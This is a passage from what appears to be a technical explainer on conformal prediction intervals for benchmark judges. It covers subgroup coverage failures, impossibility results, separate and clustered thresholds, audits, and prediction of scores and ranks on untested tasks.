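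| Errors in group D | Margin for 90% overall | Coverage in A, B and C | Coverage in D | Margin for 99.8% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 8.2 points | 90% | 90% | 15.5 points |
| Same median, heavier tail | 8.3 points | 90% | 82% | 16.1 points |
| Three times as large | 8.5 points | 91% | 43% | 24.7 points |

When group D's errors are three times as large, its coverage falls to 43%, although overall coverage is exactly 90%. The margin grows only from 8.2 to 8.5 points, because group D contributes just 2% of the calibration errors.

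In the version with the heavier tail, the errors in group D follow a Laplace distribution, in which very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The median error is 3.4 points in every group, but group D's coverage is 8 points too low because a 90% interval depends on how large the worst tenth of errors are. An evaluator who reports only the judge's median error for each subject could therefore overlook a group with poor coverage.

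### Exact coverage at every input is impossible

Vladimir Vovk showed in 2012 that when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a similar result in 2014, and Barber and colleagues summarise both.

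Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method using n calibration cases guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. For any input x and any outcome y, however implausible, we can change the distribution slightly so that a case is exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise comes from the original distribution.

Inputs vary continuously, so the original distribution has no chance of producing exactly x. Under the changed distribution, an input of exactly x therefore always comes with the outcome y, and the guarantee requires the interval at x to contain y at least 90% of the time. The chance that n calibration cases include the inserted pair is at most nε, so when ε is small, the two distributions almost always produce the same kind of data. The interval at x must therefore contain y with a probability of at least 90% − nε under the original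 distribution too. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 90%.

The same argument works for any outcome y, so the interval at x must contain each possible outcome at least 90% of the time. For expert scores between 0 and 100, the average interval would be at least 90 points wide. A method that ignored the data and reported "0 to 100" nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time would do equally well. The result applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and well-behaved ones, because a method that must maintain its coverage when the pair is inserted can't give narrow intervals when no such pair exists.

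The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because text does not vary continuously. The practical difficulty is much the same, since almost every prompt in an evaluation is new and the evaluator has no earlier errors on that exact prompt from which to set a threshold. But each of a benchmark's four named subgroups can supply many calibration cases, so the evaluator can set a separate threshold for each group, as the next section explains.

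### The price of protecting every group

A weaker aim is to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of cases, including groups that nobody has thought of. One simple method achieves this. Let δ be the smallest group share to protect and α the miss rate permitted within a group. Misses inside a group are a subset of all misses, so for any group G with a share of at least δ,

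P(miss | G) = P(miss and G)/P(G) ≤ P(miss)/δ.

If a group makes up a fraction δ of the cases and the overall miss rate is at most αδ, the group's miss rate is at most αδ/δ = α, even if every miss falls in that group. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the overall miss rate can be at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so the evaluator runs ordinary conformal prediction at 99.8% instead of 90%. The group then has at least 90% coverage.

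The last column of the table above shows how much this method widens the intervals. When errors are the same everywhere, the margin grows from 8.2 to 15.5 points, a factor of 1.9. If all the errors followed the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the factor would be 2.7. When group D's errors are three times as large, the 99.8% margin is 24.7 points, which is almost exactly what group D needs for 90% coverage but three times what the other 98% of cases need. The method also requires more data. With fewer than 499 calibration cases, position k lies beyond the end of the list and the intervals include every possible value.

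Barber and colleagues prove that little improvement is possible. Let L(c) be the smallest average width with which someone who knew the true distribution could achieve a marginal coverage of c. Any method that protects every group with a share of at least δ, for all distributions, must have an average width of at least

the minimum, over t from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − tα) × L(1 − tαδ),

whenever the inputs vary continuously. Setting t = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the best width at 99.8%. Smaller values of t correspond to a trick in which the method uses even wider intervals but sometimes returns an empty one. The fraction in front is never below 1 − α, and L(1 − tαδ) is never below L(1 − αδ). For a 90% guarantee, the trick can therefore save at most a tenth of the best width at 99.8%.

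Prediction intervals can fail a subgroup for a similar reason to the one that applies to single inputs. Suppose a method's intervals cover the true value in 99.5% of cases overall. If the missed 0.5% are spread evenly, every large group has coverage close to 99.5%. But if they all fall in a group that makes up 2% of cases, that group's coverage is only 75%. When no input appears twice and the group can be any set of inputs, the data can't rule out such a group.

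A better predictor can still help. L refers to the best intervals at 99.8% coverage, which can be wide for difficult cases and narrow for easy ones, while the method in the table gives every case the same margin. A judge with smaller errors, or whose large errors were easier to anticipate, would reduce the average width, but its intervals would still have to be wide enough for 99.8% coverage instead of 90%.

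The guarantee is arguably too strict, because it protects every collection of cases with a 2% share, including collections that have nothing in common except that the predictor does badly on them. Barber and colleagues accept this point and note that patients mainly want predictions to be accurate for people like themselves. They show that useful intervals are possible if the list of groups is simple enough relative to the amount of data. The impossibility results are therefore less of an obstacle than they first appear for an evaluator with four subjects or twenty languages. But they do rule out any claim that an interval is reliable for "every kind of user" if the kinds are not specified.

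### What low coverage in practice can mean

When prediction intervals miss too often in a subgroup, the threshold shared by all groups may be too small for that one. Alternatively, the calibration set may have been small and unrepresentative by chance, the new cases may differ from the calibration cases, or the analyst may have picked the subgroup by looking at the outcomes. Each cause needs a different remedy, and recent studies contain examples of these causes that are easy to confuse.

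A factuality experiment by Rubashevskii and colleagues, published in April 2026, shows a subgroup failure. They had language models write 300 long answers in each of eight categories, and GPT-4o labelled the claims as true or false. In each of 100 random splits, they calibrated a single cut-off for filtering claims on all the categories together, aiming for 80% of the filtered answers to contain only true claims. The table shows the average coverage for two of the models.

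| Category | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Books | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Cities | 79.3% | 86.1% |
| Events | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 65.1% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.8% |
| Average | 80.1% | 80.0% |

Both averages are on target, but Gemma's answers about artworks met the standard only 65% of the time. Selection by outcome doesn't explain the gap, because the categories existed before anyone saw the results. A shift between the calibration and test answers doesn't explain it, because both came from the same mix. A small calibration set doesn't explain it either, since the cut-off came from about 1,680 answers in each split.

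Some of the variation is chance, because the 100 splits reuse the same 300 answers per category. If a category's true coverage were 80%, its observed rate would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The observed rates have standard deviations across categories of 4.4 points for Mistral and 8.0 for Gemma, so most of the variation is real, especially for Gemma. The weak categories also differ between models, so an evaluator can't assume that the next model's intervals will fail in the same ones. Landmarks was Mistral's worst category, but Gemma met the target there.

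To reach 80% coverage, the filter also removed about 82% of the true claims in Mistral's answers and 81% in Gemma's. Raising the target for every answer in order to protect the artworks category would have removed still more.

The largest shortfalls in coverage come from groups that analysts could identify only after the fact. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets in which one of two outcomes, such as fraud, illness or mechanical failure, is less common. They combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of adjusting the predicted probabilities and ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for only 30.5% of cases with the rarer outcome, on average. In a dataset of truck components, 1.7% of which had failed, prediction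 sets from gradient-boosted models, which combine many small decision trees, covered 0.8% of the failures.

These groups are defined by outcome, so nobody can tell which one a new truck belongs to until its outcome is known. Such figures can arise even when the predictions are as good as possible for every truck. Suppose the sensor readings leave every truck with a 5% chance of failure. The prediction set "no failure" is then right for 95% of trucks in any group defined from the readings, but for none of the trucks that fail. The classifiers in the study were not perfect, so some may also have covered identifiable groups poorly, but coverage by outcome can't show how much of the shortfall came from that.

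Angelopoulos and colleagues treat coverage given the true outcome separately and call it label-conditional coverage. It is the right standard for someone who mainly wants to catch failures. When Singh and colleagues calibrated each outcome separately, coverage of the rarer outcome rose to 92.2%, but the share of prediction sets that did not contain exactly one outcome rose from 12.5% to 38.3%.

The same problem occurs in ordinary benchmark reports. If an evaluator checks a judge's prediction intervals only on answers that experts rated very low, coverage will usually look poor because the evaluator has selected for extreme ratings. Checking coverage by subject or by the judge's own score avoids this.

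Coverage can also fall short where, by the theorem, it should not. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built intervals for human ratings from the outputs of language model judges, aiming for 90% coverage. It used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this for 30 random splits. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, coverage on 1,600 summaries was mostly between 87% and 95%, depending on the method and which quality was being rated. On four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each, a method based on histograms reached only 69% to 79%. Asymmetric conformalized quantile regression, which adjusts predicted upper and lower limits, reached 97% to 99% on the same answers, but its intervals were 2.9 to 3.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so some covered nearly the whole scale.

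Sheng and colleagues calibrated on each dataset separately, so they never applied a threshold from summaries to reasoning, and the low coverage on reasoning is not a subgroup failure. They suggest that the small number of reasoning answers led to poor calibration. That can explain why coverage varied from split to split, but not why the average was so low. Random halves of a dataset are exchangeable by construction, so average coverage should be at least 90% even with 100 calibration answers. Chance should move the average of 30 splits by only one or two percentage points.

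The procedure must therefore have violated at least one condition of the theorem. The same answers may have been used both to fit the interval model and to calibrate it, which would make the calibration errors too small. Coverage was also low partly because many intervals ended just short of a rating that a human could give. Adjusting the ends to match possible ratings raised the histogram method's coverage on reasoning to between 79% and 83%. An evaluator who sees average coverage this far below target should look for a fault in the procedure before collecting more calibration data.

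Finally, the conditions in which a model works may change after calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, September 2026) reports an experiment with four open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Prediction sets calibrated on the probabilities the models gave when answering alone had 90.0% coverage on new questions. Coverage fell to 73.9%, averaged over three seeds, when the models first read messages from several other models that all gave the same wrong answer.

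The questions came from the same source in both conditions, but the models now gave less probability to the correct option. Calibration cases and new cases were no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee did not apply, and even the marginal coverage was wrong. Hu and Su distinguish this failure from the limits that Barber and colleagues proved, which hold even when the cases are exchangeable. A larger calibration set of answers given alone would not have helped, because it would only have estimated the wrong threshold more precisely.

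Evaluators risk a similar shift whenever they calibrate a judge on one model's answers and use it to grade another's. If the new model writes more persuasively, the judge may overrate its answers by more than it overrated the old ones, even with the same questions and rubric. The old 12-point margin is then not guaranteed to hold until the evaluator has checked it against human ratings of the new model's answers.

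## Restoring coverage for named subgroups

When a shared threshold covers too few cases in group D, an evaluator can set a separate threshold for that group. In this method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, the evaluator sorts the calibration cases by subgroup and runs the ordinary procedure on each subgroup. The usual guarantee then holds within each group, so average coverage in group D is at least 90%.

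Suppose experts have scored 1,000 answers to the invented benchmark, 20 of them in group D, and the judge's errors are three times as large in group D as in the other groups. The shared margin of 8.5 points gives group D only 43% coverage. The correct separate margins are 8.2 points for groups A, B and C and 24.7 points for group D. Protecting every possible group with a 2% share required a margin of about 24.7 points on every answer, so naming group D in advance makes the margin two-thirds narrower for the other 98% of answers.

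Each group now needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. In general, the minimum is 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed miss rate. These minimums apply to a single threshold on the size of the error. An evaluator who sets the upper and lower margins separately, each with a 5% miss rate, needs 19 cases per group for a 90% interval.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) filters false claims from language model answers using a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as a type of medical question. Several models estimate the probability that each claim is true. The filter then keeps claims, starting with the most probable, until the product of their probabilities falls below the group's threshold. Within each group, the chance that a filtered answer contains only true claims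 is at least the target, however poor the estimates are. The filter removes more true claims when the estimates are poor or the group is small.

### The guarantee averages over calibration sets

With separate thresholds, coverage depends more on which calibration set is drawn, because group D's threshold is based on only 20 errors. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, point out that a guarantee averaged over calibration sets permits an extreme case in which 90% of the sets give perfect coverage and the other 10% give none.

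Split conformal prediction rules out this extreme. They cite a result of Vovk's that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is no higher than

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For group D and δ = 10%, this means coverage of at least 66%. When no two errors are equal, the exact Beta distribution from the previous section gives a better figure, 82%. The table applies that distribution to all four groups.

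| Task subgroup | Calibration answers | Average coverage | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 90.0% | 1.2 points | under 0.1% |
| B | 300 | 90.0% | 1.7 points | under 0.1% |
| C | 80 | 90.1% | 3.3 points | 0.5% |
| D | 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 6.9% |

Group D's margin also varies between calibration sets. The correct margin is 24.7 points, but in four out of five sets it would fall between about 20 and 33.

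An evaluator who wants more assurance can use the largest calibration error as the threshold. For n calibration cases, the probability that coverage falls below 90% is then 0.9ⁿ, or 12% when n is 20. This probability drops below 10% at 22 cases and below 5% at 29. For group D, this threshold would raise the typical margin from about 26 points to about 32.

### Borrowing from similar groups

With many small groups, separate thresholds can be too erratic to use. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues studied this problem in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A shared threshold gave 89.8% coverage overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. These groups are defined by the true answer rather than by subject, but the calibration arithmetic is the same.

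Their remedy is to cluster groups with similar errors. They use one part of the calibration data to summarize each group's errors (the median, the 90th percentile and several percentiles between them), and a standard algorithm clusters the groups by these summaries. They use the rest of the data to set one threshold per cluster. Groups with too little data to classify get the shared threshold.

The table shows results for a 90% coverage target. The gap is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and 90%, and the figure in brackets is the average number of classes in a prediction set.

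| Calibration images per class | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 7.7 points (354) | 4.9 points (2.5) |
| 20 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 5.4 points (23) | 3.9 points (2.7) |
| 50 | 5.3 points (1.9) | 3.4 points (5.1) | 3.1 points (2.6) |
| 75 | 5.2 points (1.9) | 2.8 points (4.2) | 2.8 points (2.7) |

Clustering guarantees 90% coverage for each cluster, but not for each group within it. If the cumulative error distributions of any two groups in a cluster are never more than ε apart, each group has coverage of at least 90% − ε. In practice, ε is unknown. Based on these image experiments, Ding and colleagues suggest a shared threshold when most groups have fewer than 10 cases, clustering when most have around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds when the rarest group has at least 100.

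Clustering suits a benchmark with dozens of subjects better than one with four. Ding and colleagues' rule for choosing the number of clusters gives zero for the invented benchmark.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a group's own few cases with errors from other groups. It uses half of the group's cases to adjust the group's predictions and adds the other half to the calibration set. Its test on California incomes used 20 reference areas and up to 20 people from the area of interest. With all 20 people, the 90% intervals averaged about $175,000 wide, 67% narrower than intervals computed without them, and coverage was 93.8%.

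This guarantee is an average over groups as well as cases, and it assumes that the group of interest is exchangeable with the others. It therefore does not apply to a group that the evaluator chose because it looked difficult. The method also needs many reference groups. With only three, as in the invented benchmark, group D's intervals would be infinitely wide.

### Rare groups and heavy tails in Alzheimer's predictions

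A group can have poor coverage because it has too few calibration cases or because its large errors are larger than other groups'. More data fixes the first problem, but not the second if all groups still share one threshold. Zhong, Wang and colleagues separate the two problems in their audit *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (August 2026). They forecast biomarkers and test scores for Alzheimer's patients up to four years ahead, using two cohorts and two forecasting models. Before looking at coverage, they chose a high-risk group for each of eight attributes, such as age, genetic risk and severity of dementia, and added men as the group to check for sex.

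When a group was too small for a finite threshold, they used its largest calibration error, because an infinite band is useless to a doctor. This gives an average coverage of n/(n + 1) for a group with n calibration cases, or 83% for five. Observed coverage in small groups closely followed this formula. Among larger groups, those with heavier-tailed errors relative to everyone else's had lower coverage under a shared threshold (correlation −0.83).

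The repair has three parts:

1. Each group gets its own threshold, which deals with heavy tails.
2. Cross-validation enlarges the calibration sets. The patients are split into ten parts, and each patient's error comes from a model that did not train on that patient. Pooling these errors raised the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to 78.
3. No group's threshold may fall below the shared one. This floor protects groups that are still very small, at the cost of wider bands for groups that could have managed with less.

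The table shows the effect on carriers of APOE4, a common gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and on the much rarer patients with more severe dementia.

| Method | APOE4 carriers, 90% target | Severe dementia, 90% target | Severe dementia, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 88.9% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Separate thresholds | 91.6% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Full repair | 90.8% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

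Using separate thresholds alone made coverage worse for the severe group, because it fixed one problem but introduced the other. After the full repair, the severe group's bands were 2.1 times as wide as the pooled band at the 90% target. Its 90.0% coverage comes from only 40 visits, so the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%.

Zhong and colleagues count a method as failing when a group's coverage is more than one percentage point below the target. By that definition, at least one of the two standard methods failed in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The shared threshold failed for 44% of high-risk groups, separate thresholds for 71% and the repair for about 9%. But a group with 45 independent visits whose true coverage exactly met a 90% target would still fail this test 47% of the time, so the average shortfalls are better evidence. Under the shared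 threshold, groups defined by clinical risk fell short by 6.1 points on average (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups had no average shortfall.

Results were weakest for patients in two high-risk groups at once. For APOE4 carriers with severe dementia, coverage after the repair was only about 91%, against a target of 95%. Their calibration set had about 12 visits, which can support average coverage of at most 12/13, or about 92%, with a finite band.

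Cross-validation would not help group D. It frees up data that would otherwise go into training, but a judge with a fixed rubric needs no training on the benchmark, so all 20 expert scores are already available for calibration. Only more expert scores would make group D's threshold more stable. Cross-validation also has weaker theoretical guarantees, which is another reason to avoid it when it isn't needed. For one common version, Bian and Barber give a guarantee of only about 80% coverage when the target is 90%, although coverage usually comes close to the target in practice.

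### A survey in which separate thresholds seemed to backfire

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, are more pessimistic about separate thresholds. They predicted 4,591 American adults' answers, on a five-point scale, to a question about how AI would affect the country. They divided the respondents by race and education into 12 groups, with between 32 and 355 calibration cases each. Over 100 random splits, replacing a shared threshold with separate ones widened the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 points and slightly enlarged the prediction sets, from 3.24 to 3.28 answers.

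The gap is a poor measure of how well separate thresholds worked. Rafe and Das calculated it by subtracting the lowest group coverage from the highest in each split and averaging the differences. The test groups were about as small as the calibration groups, so sampling noise alone would typically produce a gap of more than 10 points, even if every group had a true coverage of 90%. Averaging each group's coverage over the splits before comparing groups removes much of this noise. Under the shared threshold, these averages ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%.

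Separate thresholds also raised the three lowest averages, from 86.7% to 92.5%, from 88.7% to 91.7%, and from 88.8% to 90.8%. They delivered the average coverage that the theorem guarantees, but made coverage on individual splits less predictable. The study is therefore good evidence that small groups have unstable thresholds, but weak evidence that separate thresholds are unfair.

Rafe and Das also tried a compromise similar to partial pooling of scores. They averaged each group's own threshold with the shared one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of cases in the group. This brought the gap to 13.3 points, barely below the original, and it has no coverage guarantee. The compromise could be dangerous for group D, whose own threshold would get a weight of only 29%, giving a typical margin of about 13 points and coverage of about 62%. The floor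 that Zhong and colleagues use is safer because it can only widen an interval.

### Groups that overlap or that nobody observed

Mondrian prediction puts each case in exactly one group, but an evaluator may also want 90% coverage for long answers, which occur in all four subjects. Making a separate group for every combination of subject and answer length would leave some groups with very few cases. An older solution uses the largest threshold among the groups a case belongs to, but this can make intervals much too wide.

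Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, set the threshold for each case by adding up an adjustment for every group that contains it. They choose the adjustments by quantile regression, minimizing a loss of 0.9 for each point by which an error exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each point by which the threshold exceeds an error. At the best fit, slightly raising one group's adjustment must lower the loss on misses by as much as it raises the loss on other cases. The loss falls by 0.9 per point for every miss in the group and rises by 0.1 per point for every case inside the interval, so the two changes balance when misses make up 10% of the group.

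To turn this into a guarantee, they include the new case in the regression and try out its possible outcomes. With n calibration cases and M groups, coverage in a group G then lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + M / ((n + 1) × G's share of cases).

For the four subjects plus long answers, coverage exceeds 90% by at most 0.8 points in group A. In group D the limit is 25 points, so coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90%, but the same answer may get a different interval if the method is run again.

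This method can make the bands considerably wider. Zhong and colleagues found that it gave almost the same coverage as their own repair. But in clinical-risk groups, at a 95% target and with one of the forecasting models, its bands were typically 1.68 times as wide as the pooled band, compared with 1.42 times for the repair. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also reports sets significantly larger than optimal.

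Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know who belongs to a group, for example when users have not stated their first language. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) replaces membership with a probability of membership and fits a single regression for all new cases. The coverage error shrinks as calibration data grow, but its bound is inversely proportional to the group's share. For a 2% group and 1,000 calibration cases, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative. In a test on toxic comments with 16 overlapping groups, the method came closest to the target coverage once there were more than 500 calibration comments per group on average. With 250, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments did better.

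Sometimes the groups are known but their future proportions are not. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to estimate how likely a new case is to come from each group, and gives errors from the likelier groups more weight in setting the threshold. Coverage then holds for any mixture of the groups, provided the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough. This coverage is an average over the mixture, so it can still be poor for a rare group. When there are no group labels, Wang and colleagues weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new one. This method had no guarantee, but it kept the detection rate for a language model's false answers steadier as the mix of trivia and mathematics questions changed.

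### Checking coverage after a repair

To audit coverage, an evaluator builds intervals for cases with known outcomes and counts how many contain the known outcome. If 18 of 20 do, the observed coverage is 90%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true coverage runs from 68% to 99%. If the true coverage were 80%, at least 18 of the 20 intervals would still contain the outcome about one time in five. Measuring a coverage of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 cases, and more if several come from the same person or passage.

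A small audit can still detect a large failure. Group D's 20 answers have little influence on a threshold calibrated on all 1,000, so the evaluator can use them to check the threshold's coverage in that group. With a true coverage of 43%, the threshold would typically cover about 9 of the 20 answers, and the interval of 23% to 68% would lie well below 90%.

The same 20 answers can't be used to check group D's own threshold. That threshold is the 19th smallest of their errors, so 19 of the 20 always lie within it. Leaving out one answer at a time doesn't help either, because each threshold would be the 18th smallest of the remaining 19 errors. Unless some errors were equal, the errors of exactly 18 of the 20 omitted answers would always fall within the threshold.

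The audit therefore needs new expert scores. But if the newly scored answers come from the same model and the same kind of question, it is usually better to add them to the calibration set. Adding 20 more answers would reduce the standard deviation of group D's coverage from 6.3 points to 4.6, whereas an audit of 20 could only narrow the coverage to a range about 30 points wide. Audits are most useful when the theorem may not apply, such as after a change of model, rubric or user population.

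An audit should report the number of cases, the coverage and the average width for each group. If the audit left out the width, a method that returned "0 to 100" for every answer would look perfect. If the evaluator highlights the worst of many groups, that group's interval needs the same adjustment for selection as the lowest subgroup score.

### Who names the groups

Every coverage guarantee for a named group depends on how the group is defined. If the evaluator merged groups C and D, the correct margin for 90% coverage of the merged group would be about 12 points. Coverage would then be about 98% in group C and 57% in group D, but reporting 90% for the merged group would still be accurate. A developer who wants good results therefore has a reason to prefer broad groups, because merging groups can hide low coverage without changing any data.

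It is better to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, with help from people who know where failure would do harm. Zhong and colleagues could name their high-risk groups in advance because doctors already knew the risk factors. For a benchmark, a deployer might name the languages its customers speak, and a safety tester might name the harm categories with the worst consequences. Each named subgroup needs at least 22 expert scores for 90% confidence in 90% coverage, and about 100 to bring the standard deviation of coverage down to 3 percentage points.

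Evaluators can also search for groups they did not expect, using one part of the data to find where errors are large and another to set the thresholds, though no search can find every such group. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews the weaker targets proposed since the impossibility results. Dividing cases into fixed bins works, but each bin needs enough data, so a moderate calibration set supports only a coarse division.

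Unnamed groups are protected only as part of larger ones, so a dialect that makes up a tenth of group A could still go entirely uncovered. An evaluator can give such a dialect its own threshold only after someone has noticed the group and collected calibration data for it.

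## Predicting performance on a kind of task that was not tested

People often want to use a model for tasks its benchmark didn't cover. Suppose a company needs to know how well the model from the invented benchmark would do in a fifth subject, E, for which nobody has written questions. The 1,000 answers show how well the model does in A, B, C and D. The only evidence of how much its score in E might differ from its scores in those subjects is how much those four scores differ from one another.

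### Four subgroups count as four observations

The four scores have a mean of 67.5% and a standard deviation of 22.2 points. For the average over all subjects of this kind, the 95% margin based on Student's t distribution was 35 points. A prediction for E also has to allow for E's own distance from that average, so the margin is

3.18 × 22.2 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 79 points.

The interval runs from below 0% to above 100%, so it includes every possible score. This is partly because a normal distribution is not bounded at 0% and 100%. Doing the same calculation in log-odds and converting back gives 4% to 99%, which is hardly more useful.

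Even with unlimited questions in all four subjects, the margin would be about 76 points. Adding subjects narrows the margin, but only up to a point. In the table, only the number of subgroups changes, and the standard deviation stays at 22.2 points.

| Subgroups tested | 95% margin for the average | 95% margin for one new subgroup | Chance that the new score falls within the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
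| 4 | 35 points | 79 points | 60% |
| 10 | 16 points | 53 points | 82% |
| 19 | 11 points | 48 points | 90% |
| 57 | 6 points | 45 points | 97% |

However many subgroups an evaluator tests, the margin for a new one never falls below about 43 points.

The last column does not assume a normal distribution. If the scores of A, B, C, D and E are exchangeable and no two are equal, E is equally likely to take any of the five places from lowest to highest. It is lowest or highest with probability 1/5 each, so it lies between 40% and 90% with probability 3/5. With G tested subgroups, this probability is (G − 1)/(G + 1), which reaches 90% at 19 subgroups and 95% at 39. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, give the same condition for a method that draws one observation from each group, where a useful two-sided interval with miss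 rate α needs at least 2/α − 1 groups. E scores at least 40% with probability 4/5, and a lower limit that holds with 90% probability needs only nine tested subgroups.

These probabilities ignore measurement noise. Group D's 40% comes from only 20 answers, so the lower end of the observed range is itself uncertain.

Testing more subgroups makes the range of their scores more likely to include the score on a new subgroup, but the range can still be wide. Gemma 2 9B scored between 39% and 95% on the 57 MMLU subjects, and its score on an exchangeable 58th subject would have a 97% probability of falling in that range. The range is 56 points wide, while the margin for the model's average across such subjects was about 4 points.

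The same limit applies to predictions about single answers, such as the score an expert would give to an answer in subject E. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends conformal prediction to a case from an unseen group. As Mallick and colleagues describe the method, each of K calibration groups gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its cases, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely large error that represents the new group. Group A's 600 errors together count as much as group D's 20. With four groups, a fifth of the weight is on the infinite error, so no finite interval has guaranteed coverage above 80%.

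An evaluator can get a finite interval from fewer groups by giving up the coverage guarantee. One of Dunn and colleagues' methods averages the distributions observed in the groups and takes the interval's limits from that average. It works with any number of groups, but their proof of correct coverage holds only as the number of groups tends to infinity.

### Predicting a rank instead of a score

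Someone choosing between models may care more about whether a model will beat the alternatives on a new task than about its score. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) predict a model's rank on a new task in two stages. They count ranks from the bottom, so the best of 15 models has rank 15.

1. Within each task, they compare every pair of models on the same items with a paired t-test. Holm's procedure makes the tests stricter, to allow for the many comparisons that involve each model.
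2. They count the significant results. If 6 of the other 14 models are significantly worse than a model and 3 are significantly better, its rank confidence interval on that task runs from 7 to 12.
3. They sort the lower ends of the model's intervals across all the tasks, sort the upper ends separately, and take one value from each list as the limits of a prediction interval for a new task.

With 47 tasks, for example, the lower limit is the 12th lowest of the lower ends, and the upper limit is the 12th highest of the upper ends. If a new task is exchangeable with these 47, the chance that its lower end falls below the lower limit is at most 12/48, or 25%, and the chance that its upper end falls above the upper limit is also at most 25%. The new task's confidence interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the model's true rank. These three probabilities add up to at most 55%, so coverage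 is guaranteed to be at least 45%.

The first stage matters because a common and simpler method, bootstrapping each task's items, can badly understate the uncertainty in ranks when models are tied. In simulations with 10 or 30 models, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Their own intervals had 98% coverage even with ties. If five models are equally good, a valid interval for each has to include all five places. But a model that does best on the observed items by chance will also do best in most resamples, so its bootstrap interval can be too short.

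In simulations, the second stage's prediction intervals covered the true rank on new tasks more often than guaranteed. Intervals with a guaranteed coverage of 40% to 48% contained it 69% to 99% of the time, depending on the set-up. As with scores, using more tasks did not narrow the intervals in one set-up with 30 models and 200 observations per task, where they spanned about 30% of the ranking with either 20 or 60 tasks.

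### Rank intervals on two real benchmarks

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets of tabular data. TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins. The Elo ranking placed one tuned version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple model, above five other models, but the rank intervals put every version of k-nearest neighbours at the bottom.

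Two of the top models, CatBoost (based on decision trees) and RealMLP (a neural network), had identical prediction intervals, but RealMLP's rank was more certain on datasets with a numerical outcome, and CatBoost's was more certain on datasets with several categories. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that RealMLP is likely to beat CatBoost on a new dataset with a numerical outcome. That doesn't follow from the widths of the intervals, because a narrow interval means that a rank is certain, not that it is high.

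For MMLU, they used the results of 15 language models, built prediction intervals from 47 subjects and held out the other 10 at random. For every model, the intervals met the guaranteed 45% coverage. This is a weak test, because a model whose interval held in 5 of 10 subjects could have a true coverage anywhere from 19% to 81%. Because the true ranks are unknown, they also checked whether each held-out subject's rank confidence interval lay inside the prediction interval. Random selection made the held-out subjects exchangeable with the other 47, so the test could reveal a mistake in the method, but not whether MMLU's subjects resemble the next subject a user will ask about.

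A guarantee of 45% is also too low for most decisions. With 47 subjects, the guarantee could have been about 91% if each model's interval had run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end across subjects. Those intervals would probably have covered almost the whole ranking. The 15 models were nearly indistinguishable in subjects such as abstract algebra and virology, so each could have had almost any rank there, and one such subject is enough to widen the interval.

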